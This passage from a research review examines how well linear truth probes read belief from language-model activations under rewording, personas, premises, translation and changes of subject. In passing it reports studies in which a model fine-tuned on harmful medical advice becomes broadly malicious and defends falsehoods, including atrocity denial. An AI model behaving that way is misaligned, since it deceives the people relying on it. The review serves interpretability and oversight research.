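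The explanation may differ from the one for counting, however. When the model was asked whether the statement was correct, a probe trained on three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on other three-step problems, so there may have been little information for any linear probe to find. The numbers in these problems go up to 99 and the wrong answers are off by at most 10, so the model may have to recognise that 87 times 64 is 5,568 and not 5,573 without writing anything down. It could take a shortcut here too, because for a single addition, subtraction or multiplication, checking the last digit catches every wrong answer except those off by exactly 10.

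Poulis and colleagues caution that their sentences get longer as the tasks get harder, so they can't rule out an effect of length. Their examples suggest that length isn't the main cause of the counting failure. The conjunction about Paris and Dortmund has 21 words in its full form and the five-city sentence has 14, yet the single-fact probe handled conjunctions well. They also trained and tested probes on lists of three and four cities. Performance dropped when the list went from two cities to three, then fell very little at four and five. Length alone should have produced a more gradual decline, but the drop came at three cities, where the model can no longer treat the claim as a conjunction and has to count.

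The same difficulty boundary appeared in all four models tested, but the largest has only about 9 billion parameters. Larger models may be able to do more of the counting before the last token, but it isn't known whether their probes would then transfer.

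## Do readings survive rewording and changes in the surrounding text?

Truth gets harder to read from a model's activations as a statement's wording becomes less familiar. The surrounding text can also shift a statement's reading, and irrelevant text sometimes shifts it as much as relevant text does. Some of these shifts may be correct, though. If a prompt asks a model to speak as a scholar from the year 1500, it isn't obvious that "The sun orbits the Earth" should get the same reading as it would without the prompt.

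### Making statements unfamiliar

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2). They used Azaria and Mitchell's simple sentences and three benchmarks: MMLU (school and professional exams), OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA. They joined each benchmark question to one of its possible answers and treated the pair as a statement. They then used software to alter the statements in five ways. The examples here are invented.

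| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba |
| Typos, one to five per statement | Oranjestad is a ciyt in Arba |
| Stray punctuation, every 5 to 25 characters | Oranjestad; is a city i,n Aruba |
| Inverted word order ("Yoda speak") | A city in Aruba, Oranjestad is |
| Negation | Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba |
| Translation into French or Spanish | Oranjestad est une ville d'Aruba |

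They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/10.

Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how rarely similar text appeared in the training data, which most developers keep private. OLMo's training data are public, so they could check the estimate there. Across twelve versions of the simple sentences, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the sentences' word sequences appeared in the data. That is a good correlation, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

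For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" each had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered simple sentences. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores for each set of statements, so a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Statements | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own answer |
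|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true/false | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main text swaps the two probes' slopes for the simple sentences, but the difference is well within the margin of error.)

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but they can't be standardised in the usual way. With a single predictor, such a slope would equal the correlation and couldn't go below −1. The slopes therefore show which scores fell faster, but not by how many points a typo lowers AUROC.

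Gemma 3 is an exception to the general decline. The non-linear probe's slope on the simple sentences was only −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter model and −0.17 for the 12-billion one. The linear probe looks even steadier, with slopes and standard errors of 0.00 on nearly every set. But a working probe's score would vary at least a little between versions, so the linear probe may have learned nothing and scored 0.5 throughout. Gemma may still be robust, but its linear probes are poor evidence of that.

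### Retraining the probe on altered text

When a probe trained on clean sentences fails on misspelt ones, the model may still separate true from false, but along a direction the probe doesn't measure, or the separation itself may have faded. Haller and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by training a new probe on each altered version and testing it on held-out statements with the same kind of alteration. The new probe can use whatever direction works for misspelt text, so if it still does badly, the cause is weaker separation in the activations rather than a mismatched direction.

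Retrained probes scored as well on negated sentences as on the originals, so the activations did not cause the errors on negation. For typos, stray punctuation and inverted word order, scores fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, even after retraining.

Gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the decline either. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. AUROC was higher throughout, but the non-linear probe's decline was steeper, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses among four options, but if missing knowledge were the main problem, the decline should still have been much gentler on this subset.

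Retraining the probes still leaves a gap in the argument, because the researchers chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process a garbled sentence, as it does for a negated one, so the truth might still be readable a few layers later.

The choice of layers matters most for one of their more surprising results, that the largest model was the least robust. These are the slopes for the simple sentences:

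| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The probes did worst on the 70-billion-parameter model, although its own answers held up best. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the second half of the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers well, but the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and they tested none between layer 28 and the eighth from last. Sturgeon and colleagues took most of their readings from layer 56 of the closely related Llama 3.3 70B. At that layer, a probe trained on plain text worked on chat-formatted text, with an AUROC of 0.92, but performance dropped to chance at layers 24 to 30. A poor choice of layers could therefore account for much of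 the 70-billion-parameter model's apparent fragility, and the robustness of its answers suggests that it could still tell true statements from false ones.

Retraining also makes comparing a statement with its paraphrase much less meaningful, because a consistency test needs the same probe for both versions. The slopes measure how well truth can be recovered from altered text, but a probe could pass or fail the consistency test at any given slope.

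### Do the edits preserve meaning?

Random edits can make a true statement false. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" has 34 characters, so if five typos land on different characters at random, there is a 15% chance that one of them hits the "1". If it becomes a 7, the statement is false but keeps the label "true". Suppose this happens to one true statement in ten. A perfect probe would score those statements the same as the false ones, so even its AUROC would drop from 1.0 to 0.95. Heavier editing both raises perplexity and corrupts more labels, so we'd expect AUROC to fall steadily as perplexity rises, whether or not the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones is brittle.

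A typo can also make a statement unreadable without making it false. Someone who doesn't recognise the claim in "Ornjestda i a cty n Arba" can still believe that Oranjestad is in Aruba. Llama 3.1 8B's own answers on the simple sentences declined faster than the probes' scores, which fits a failure of recognition and gives no reason to think the model holds different beliefs about correctly and incorrectly spelt cities.

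Inverted word order is a better test because it keeps every word and human readers have no trouble with it. Inversion lowered scores about as much as the perplexity of the inverted sentences would predict. But the probe reads the last token, which belongs to "Aruba" in the original sentence and to "is" in the inverted one. Vicidomini's experiments with full stops showed that the last token can matter a good deal.

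The differences between MMLU subjects may also be due to item length. Truth was much more fragile for world history (a slope of −2.04) than for sociology (−0.57), although the original AUROCs were similar, at 0.83 and 0.80. The history items are over ten times as long. Haller and colleagues found no sign that subjects with more familiar wording were more robust, and they therefore doubt that more training data would help. Because length varies so much between subjects, the comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion.

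Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewordings would make a better test than punctuation noise. They didn't use any because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that are unusual enough and still mean the same thing. Their results make it doubtful that readings survive damaged or strange text, but don't show whether they survive ordinary paraphrase.

### Adding an instruction

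Changing only the text around a statement avoids damaging its meaning. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions found with this added text were nearly at right angles to those found with bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on the new prompts, with sharp drops at particular layers for simple and negated sentences about cities. Probes for arithmetic lost less accuracy.

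Asking about correctness does not seem to be enough on its own to change how the model represents truth. In a control experiment, Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", and the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation wasn't responsible.

The position of the reading probably explains much of this. Adding "Answer:" moves the last token from the statement's full stop to the point where the model is about to reply. In their copying experiment, Marks and Tegmark found influential activations in both places. A probe moved from the first position to the second may read the forthcoming answer instead of an assessment of the statement.

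The question still matters to some extent. Two other control prompts kept "Answer:" but began with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsensical "Green table running bright." Both changed the truth directions, but less than a question about correctness did. Four differently worded questions produced very similar directions.

Probes can also generalize better when the prompt asks the model to judge whether a statement is correct. With this instruction, the one-step arithmetic probe's average AUROC on single, negated and joined city facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-step probe, which did poorly on bare statements, reached 0.96. In the two Gemma models, the gain appeared for probes trained on counting instead. One explanation is that the model prepares the same kind of answer ("yes" or "no") for sums and cities. If so, the probes transfer better because they detect a shared answer format,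 and it isn't clear that this brings them closer to measuring belief.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary chat formatting moved all the scores up or down without much affecting their order. A fixed threshold of 0.5 could then classify the same statement as true in plain text and false in a chat, while AUROC, which depends only on the order, would barely change. The researchers therefore report differences between readings rather than raw values.

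### Adding a premise

A probe's reading of a statement should change when a relevant premise comes before it, so a constant reading would be a fault. Schouten and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and OLMo models. Some prompts described a picture that the model couldn't see, then made a further claim about it. Others gave facts relevant to a school science question, then an answer. The researchers presented each claim alone and after its original premise, a denial of that premise, an unrelated premise, or random characters.

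Their error score is the effect of irrelevant text divided by the effect of the real premise. Suppose a probe's reading for a claim is 0.5 alone, 0.7 after its real premise and 0.6 after an unrelated one. The error is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. An ideal probe would score 0, and a score of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the reading as far as relevant text does. This table shows logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer. The two middle columns give average readings for claims that the premise supports.

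| Material | Premises in training data? | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | Error, unrelated premise | Error, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | no | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Pictures | no | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| | yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The probes respond to real premises in the right direction, even when their training data contained none. But for probes trained without premises, a string of random characters moves the readings about as much as a real premise does. Training with premises roughly halves this error, but it remains large. The error is measured as the random string's effect divided by the real premise's effect, which exaggerates the problem for claims that the real premise hardly affects. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wasn't consistently better than the 7-billion one.

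Denying a premise lowers the readings from the probes trained with premises by 0.32 for science questions but by only 0.09 for pictures, which is the reverse of what we should expect. The model has its own information about science, so it could reasonably ignore a prompt that denies that New York is in the northern hemisphere. For pictures it has only the prompt to go on, so a denial should matter a lot. The picture claims may contain giveaway wording, a known weakness of that dataset. Another possible explanation is that the phrase "four children are playing in some water" makes "the children are wet" seem likelier even when the prompt calls the description incorrect. A probe that responds to such associations isn't measuring a considered judgement about the picture.

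Schouten and colleagues also found that, in OLMo's later layers, readings depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat statements in its prompt as true, even ones it would otherwise treat as false.

Some of this sensitivity is not noise. When researchers pushed Llama-2-13B's activations for affirmed premises towards "false", the readings for subsequent claims that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the readings for contradicted claims rose. The model therefore seems to use the information along these directions when it draws inferences. This is some evidence that the standard of use is met, which stability tests can't show.

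### Games, conversations and characters

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by either "Yes" or "No". The probe read the activation for the answer word and separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They then added a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the assistant gives two reversed answers. On new science questions after this exchange, the probe scored the wrong answers above the right ones.

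Jayabahu's probe failed similarly in the game with allies and rivals, because its training examples never separated the truth from the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues suspected the same cause and retrained their probe on a mixture of normal and opposite-day examples, so that it could fit both only by tracking factual correctness.

The repaired probe still inverted in other conversations. In one, a model talks about being conscious, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings flipped for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Both conversations were scripts that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma as though it had written them, but a live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious,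 the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. This counts against the idea that mentioning a claim is enough to make it look true, although the story and the conversations also differ in content. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation and that its representations change to suit that role.

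Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, explicitly assigned Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. Probe readings for falsehoods that people believed at the time moved towards "true", and so did the models' answers. The models accepted between 41% and 89% of these falsehoods, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona.

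The change in a probe's reading under a persona seems to explain little of the change in the model's answers. Ghosh found that removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on answers by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for example, removing the directions would reverse at most about 8 of the 60 points. Readings from a probe placed where the model produces its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing that probe's direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%. A reading can therefore predict a model's answer very well while playing little part in causing it. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect and used only linear probes, so the persona could still act non-linearly through some representation of truth.

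Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller shifts. They tested 15 characters, including ten historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's accepted falsehoods included claims about the luminiferous aether, a substance once thought to carry light. When they prompted the model to play a character, readings for the accepted falsehoods rose relative to those for the rejected ones, and this held for all 15 characters. But the readings for accepted falsehoods stayed close to those for other false statements, even though the model answered in character every time they asked about its identity.

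The two studies agree on the direction of the effect. The range of 41% to 89% describes answers, so it doesn't conflict with a small change in readings. A model's answers can change almost completely while the readings change only a little.

### When is a shift an error?

Whether a shift in the reading counts as an error depends on what the probe is meant to measure. The table shows how readings should respond for each of three things it might be meant to measure.

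| Change to the text | The model's own belief | What the character believes | The answer the prompt calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos or chat formatting | No change | No change | No change |
| "Today is opposite day" | No change | No change | Reversal |
| "You are a scholar living in 1500" | No change | Old errors rise, modern discoveries fall | Old errors rise, modern discoveries fall |
| A relevant premise about an unseen picture | Change to fit the premise | Change to fit the premise | Change to fit the premise |

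Opposite day is the clearest case. Someone playing the game still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, and has to know it to give the opposite answer. So if a probe's reading flips during the game, it is wrong as a measure of belief, on any account of belief, and fits only the expected answer.

Shifts between personas are harder to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a probe reading taken in an ordinary chat is already a reading of a character. If the reading shifts when the character changes, it might still be accurate, because the probe would now be reading a different character's beliefs. The column headed "the model's own belief" would have no clear meaning unless the model also has beliefs of its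 own, separate from those of its characters.

If researchers can use this defence to explain any awkward shift as role-play, no change of context could ever count against a probe. The explanation has to predict which readings will change and which won't. That prediction was fairly accurate in the chakra conversation, where readings on general science held while those on chakras flipped.

The historical characters allow a stricter check, because someone from 1500 should reject modern discoveries as well as accept old errors. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts and light fine-tuning raised readings for the old errors relative to other falsehoods but didn't lower readings for truths the character would have rejected. Readings of the model's own beliefs shouldn't have changed at all, and readings of the character's beliefs should have changed in both directions, so the results fit neither.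 The probes may be measuring how well a statement fits its context. Random facts of the same length, or facts about other characters, didn't reproduce the effect, so longer prompts alone don't explain it.

A model's behavior under pressure helps distinguish a performance from a change of view. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model state a false claim, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and shifts in readings are again on the scale from 0 (average false statement) to 1 (average true statement).

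| Training | Shift in readings | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer examples in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's voice and worldview | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice, which makes the model broadly malicious | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly trained models maintained true statements 65% of the time when challenged, so they didn't retract everything that was questioned. They often retracted the false claim while staying in character. This looks like role-play, which is consistent with the small shift in readings. Within these models, statements with higher readings were also more likely to be maintained when challenged, though the correlation was only 0.21.

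The third kind of training shifted readings most for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. The models also defended false claims and reasoned from them, so those shifts are hard to call a probe error. Still, readings alone don't settle the matter. In the second and third rows, the models stood by their claims about equally often, although one shift was more than twice the other.

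A change of character may also move the truth direction, in which case an unchanged probe could show a shift that never happened. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that probes for those traits vary in how well they work as a result. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this by retraining their truth probes. The new direction was close to the original after light fine-tuning, with an average cosine of 0.82, but the average was only 0.40 after the longer character training. The retrained probes scored modern truths lower, as would be expected from a real change of worldview, and the models denied those truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The original probe also showed scores rising for old errors, but it did not show them falling for modern truths.

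## Do readings carry over to other languages?

Researchers can read truth from a model's activations in many languages if they train a probe in each one. It is much less clear whether a probe trained in English works in other languages, because few studies have tested this. In those studies, English-trained probes ranged from as accurate as a probe retrained in the other language to no better than guessing.

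Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it replaces nearly every token while keeping the claim. Names are the main exception. "La ville de Paris se trouve en France" still contains "Paris" and "France", so a probe that responds to those two tokens could pass. Arabic, Chinese and Russian are better test languages because they write the names in other scripts. But a probe that tracks the association between Paris and France could still pass, since the two places are associated in Arabic text too.

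Marks and Tegmark's Spanish–English translation set consists of English sentences about Spanish words, so it doesn't test whether readings carry over to other languages. The high accuracies Garg lists for it show transfer from cities to vocabulary within English.

### Moving a probe or retraining it

One way to test a new language is to train a probe on English statements and apply it unchanged. Another is to train a new probe on translated statements and test it on held-out translations. The two tests can give completely different results. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy example in which each activation has two numbers.

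| Claims | English activations | Arabic activations |
|---|---|---|
| Two true claims | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (4, 7) and (6, 7) |
| Two false claims | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) | (4, 3) and (6, 3) |

A probe trained on English learns to use the first number. In Arabic, that number is 4 or 6 whether the claim is true or false, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5. A probe retrained on Arabic uses the second number and separates true claims from false ones perfectly, so the Arabic numbers do contain information about truth, but in a different direction from the English ones.

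Language can also shift every activation by the same amount. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives some evidence for this. It blended a model's activations for "capital of Canada" with those for the Dutch equivalent, and did the same for other facts. Accuracy on the blends was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, as we'd expect if an activation is roughly the sum of one part for the fact and another for the language.

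Such a shift, like the one caused by chat formatting, can move readings across a fixed threshold without changing their order. AUROC alone would not show this, but comparing the reading for each translation with the reading for its English original would.

### Probes retrained in each language

The broadest evidence comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They trained a logistic regression probe for each language on half the claims and tested it on the rest. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the model's own preference for answering TRUE over FALSE. "Others" is the average of the seven other languages.

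| Model | Probe, English | Probe, others | Own answer, English | Own answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.923 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.740 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.834 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.942 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.865 |
| Average of all eight | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.870 | 0.823 |

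The most striking case is Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but the probe reached 0.871. The model's activations therefore contained a good deal of information that its answers didn't reflect.

These results may make the probes look slightly better than they are, because the study reports results from the best layer for each language. The claims are also repetitive. Nearly three-quarters state that two places are twin cities or share a border, or that a place has a certain official language. A probe could do fairly well on such claims by learning which names tend to appear together, and a wording-only baseline like Garg's would help show how well.

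Haller and colleagues also retrained their probes, using machine translations into French and Spanish, but got a less encouraging result. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true/false sentences, translation lowered AUROC markedly without measurably raising perplexity. They conclude that truth can become harder for probes to read even when the text is familiar to the model.

That conclusion relies on comparing perplexity across languages, which is risky. Tokenisers often split French and Spanish words into more pieces than English ones, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict, so perplexity per token can be low even if the model handles the language less well. Haller and colleagues also kept the layer that worked best for the original English sentences, while Ahmad and colleagues chose a layer for each language. This could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

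How well readings carry over to a language probably also depends on how much text in that language the model was trained on. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which detects incorrect answers from activations, scored 98.4% on English and 96.2% on French with Mistral 7B on one benchmark. Scores were lower for Bangla and lowest for Amharic, which is rare in the model's training data.

### Probes trained in English

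There is very little direct evidence on whether readings from statement-truth probes carry over to other languages. The main example is *Truth is Universal*, which tested English-trained probes on German versions of the statements. German is one of the easier choices because it is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet and is common in training data. Success in German would be little evidence that the probes work in Arabic or Hindi.

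*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested answer-correctness probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered questions about a passage, and the probes predicted whether each answer was faithful to it. On Hinglish, probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939, and probes trained on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991.

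The Hindi figures are weaker evidence of transfer between languages than they seem. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some of the words in the Hindi ones with English, so the Hindi-trained probes were tested on slightly altered versions of their training questions. Also, fewer than 1% of Mistral's Hinglish answers were faithful, which leaves at most 22 faithful answers to test on.

The scoring is also a problem for both kinds of probe. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. A correct ten-word sentence that contains a two-word reference answer scores 0.33, below the required 0.5. A probe could therefore do well in any language by detecting long answers.

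Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, compared both designs on the same Arabic questions, using six models. These are the AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers:

| Model | Trained on Arabic, tested on Arabic | Trained on English, tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Silma 9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
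| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |

After transfer, the probe did as well as before on Phi-4-mini but no better than chance on Silma. Surprisingly, the two worst results came from Silma and ALLaM, the models built specifically for Arabic. Silma's 0.43 probably isn't a real inversion of true and false, since the test had only 193 questions. A low score in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the model's activations contain no usable information in Arabic.

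But unlike ordinary truth probes, these detectors use measures of how much activations and attention change from one layer to the next, along with the model's output probabilities. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the English and Arabic inputs separately, which removes any overall shift between the languages. A fixed truth direction could do better or worse across languages than these detectors.

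Indirect evidence also suggests that the direction of truth changes with language. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of translated claims to find a rotation and shift that line up a model's activations for another language with its English ones. Applying this correction at three layers raised the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B's own answers in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841, without changing the model's weights. Across all models and languages, the average rose from 0.820 to 0.853, but when they paired each claim with the wrong English one, the average fell to 0.621.

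A rotation can't add information, so the correction must have made existing information easier for the rest of the model to use. An English-trained probe might need the same correction. But the corrected activations still pass through later layers, so the improvement doesn't measure the angle between the English and Arabic truth directions. Ahmad and colleagues tried to measure an angle between truth and the model's output direction, but got about 90° in every language, including English, which is what two random directions would give.

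The layer probably matters too. In Llama 2 and BLOOM, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that activations for different languages become more similar up to the middle layers, then less similar in the final ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, though Japanese and Korean didn't fully converge with the other languages. A middle layer is therefore the best place to test an English-trained probe on other languages, and if the probe failed at the last layer, that would be weak evidence against a shared truth direction.

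### A negation direction that works across languages

The strongest evidence for a shared direction concerns negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues took 150 pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether they contained "not". They subtracted the average activation of the affirmative sentences from that of the negated ones to get a direction for negation. While a model translated a new sentence, they added this direction to the sentence's activations to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one.

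A change counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost a negation, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its content. The table shows success rates for translating into English from four languages that Nguyen and colleagues had not used to find or tune the direction.

| Source language | Gemma 3 4B, added / removed | Qwen3.5 9B, added / removed | Llama 3.1 8B, added / removed |
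|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 98.0% / 99.0% | 99.0% / 96.0% | 97.9% / 91.9% |
| Hindi | 97.0% / 93.9% | 98.0% / 96.0% | 89.0% / 88.0% |
| Arabic | 100.0% / 97.0% | 100.0% / 95.0% | 95.9% / 94.9% |
| Indonesian | 99.0% / 98.0% | 98.0% / 99.0% | 85.6% / 88.5% |

The lowest rates were 85.6% for adding a negation and 88.0% for removing one, while random directions typically had no effect. The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". When models translated negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling", subtracting the Chinese version of the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 cases. Results were weaker on longer, more natural sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, where the English direction added a negation in only 58% of cases for Vietnamese.

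This is good evidence that models can represent an abstract feature, negation, in much the same way across languages and use it. But whether a sentence is negated is different from whether it is true. "Paris is not in Germany" and "Paris is not in France" are both negated, so they fall on the same side of this direction, although only the first is true. Translating a sentence also doesn't require judging whether it is true.

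A model has to represent negation to work out whether a negated statement is true, so a representation shared across languages makes it more plausible that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated English statements will handle negation in Hindi. But sharing could also help a probe that doesn't track truth pass the negation test in other languages. Some of Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had learned to detect "not" instead of truth. If such a probe responds to a shared negation feature, it will also give opposite readings to a Hindi statement and its negation. Checking the readings against true/false labels would expose the fault, but repeating the negation test in more languages wouldn't.

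### Does the model know the fact in both languages?

A probe can give different readings for a statement and its translation because the model recalls the fact in only one of the languages. *SWORD* (2026) had models judge 2,500 statements in each of eight languages and found that their judgements of the same statement were inconsistent across languages. Ahmad and colleagues found that models misjudged, in another language, an average of 15.7% of the claims they had judged correctly in English.

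This can lower the score of a probe that works perfectly. Suppose a probe gives 1 to every true statement the model recognises, 0 to every false one it recognises, and 0.5 when the model has no idea. If the model has no idea about a share u of both the true and the false statements, the only uninformative pairs are those where it recognises neither statement. They make up u² of all pairs and count as half a win each, so

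AUROC = 1 − u²/2.

If the model recognises 80% of statements in English and 60% in Hindi, the probe's AUROC is 0.98 in English and 0.92 in Hindi, without any fault in the probe. By the same formula, a fall in recognised statements from about 64% to 58% would be enough to produce the average drop from 0.935 to 0.910 in Ahmad and colleagues' retrained probes.

The obvious control is to keep only facts that the model answers correctly in both languages. A researcher could do this as follows:

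1. Ask an open question about each fact in English and Hindi, such as "Which country is Oranjestad in?", using several wordings.
2. Keep the facts that the model gets right every time in both languages.
3. Have a bilingual speaker check the translations of the true and false statements about those facts.
4. Apply the English-trained probe to both versions and compare the readings pair by pair.
5. Train a Hindi probe at the same layer, using other facts, to see how well any linear probe can do there.

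Open questions are better than true/false ones because they are harder to answer correctly by guessing. If a model knows 60% of the facts in both languages and guesses on the rest, it will get another 10% of the true/false questions right in both by chance. The model would then have guessed one in seven of the retained facts.

Filtering on English answers alone isn't enough to show that a model knows a fact in other languages. In a separate test, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the facts that Qwen3 8B got right in English, and it got 87.8% of them right in the other languages. The figure was 94.7% for questions translated by Google's system and 72.5% for those translated by two weaker systems, although the weaker group had only 59 questions. Poor translations may therefore explain some apparent gaps in knowledge. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) found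 that models handle questions about universal knowledge better across languages than questions that depend on a place or time, so basic science makes safer test material than local politics.

A software fault can also look like ignorance. In an early run, Ahmad and colleagues' tokeniser for DeepSeek 67B deleted all non-Latin text, so all the Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompts became identical. The model's AUROC in Chinese was 0.501 with this tokeniser and 0.855 with a working one.

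The control has a weakness, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Llama 3.2 3B judged Arabic claims almost at random, although a probe could classify them as true or false fairly well. Filtering on the model's judgements would needlessly discard about half the claims. The retrained probe in the last step helps because, if it succeeds where the English-trained probe fails, the problem is that probe's direction and not the model's knowledge.

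Different readings across languages may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than a fault in the probe. If a model firmly accepts a claim in English and firmly rejects its Hindi translation, a probe that tracks what the model accepts should give two different readings. Both would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the model holds a single belief across languages. Such claims are worth keeping as a separate test set, because a probe that correctly classifies them as true or false in both languages must be tracking something other than what the model accepts in each.

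## Does a probe trained on one subject work on others?

A probe trained on one subject usually works on another if both consist of short factual statements. It often fails if the new subject involves a different kind of task, such as solving word problems, or a different reason for saying something false, such as pleasing the user. Training on many subjects helps, but researchers disagree about how much it helps on subjects left out of the training.

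### Early successes with factual statements

Azaria and Mitchell tested every probe on a topic absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by learning which facts go together in that topic. They also trained the same kind of classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. These are the results for the best layer of OPT-6.7b:

| Topic left out | Probe on OPT-6.7b | Same classifier on BERT |
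|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 54% |
| Companies | 81% | 55% |
| Inventions | 73% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 53% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 56% |
| Animals | 61% | 52% |

BERT's scores are close to chance, so the general style of the sentences doesn't reveal which ones are true. Transfer to cities and companies was impressive for 2023. The scores for elements and animals are harder to interpret, because transfer may have failed or OPT-6.7b may have learned little about those subjects. To tell which, we would need to know how well a probe trained on some animal sentences does on others.

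Garg turns this idea into a formula. Every probe score has a floor, which is what simple inputs such as the wording already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the full input. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

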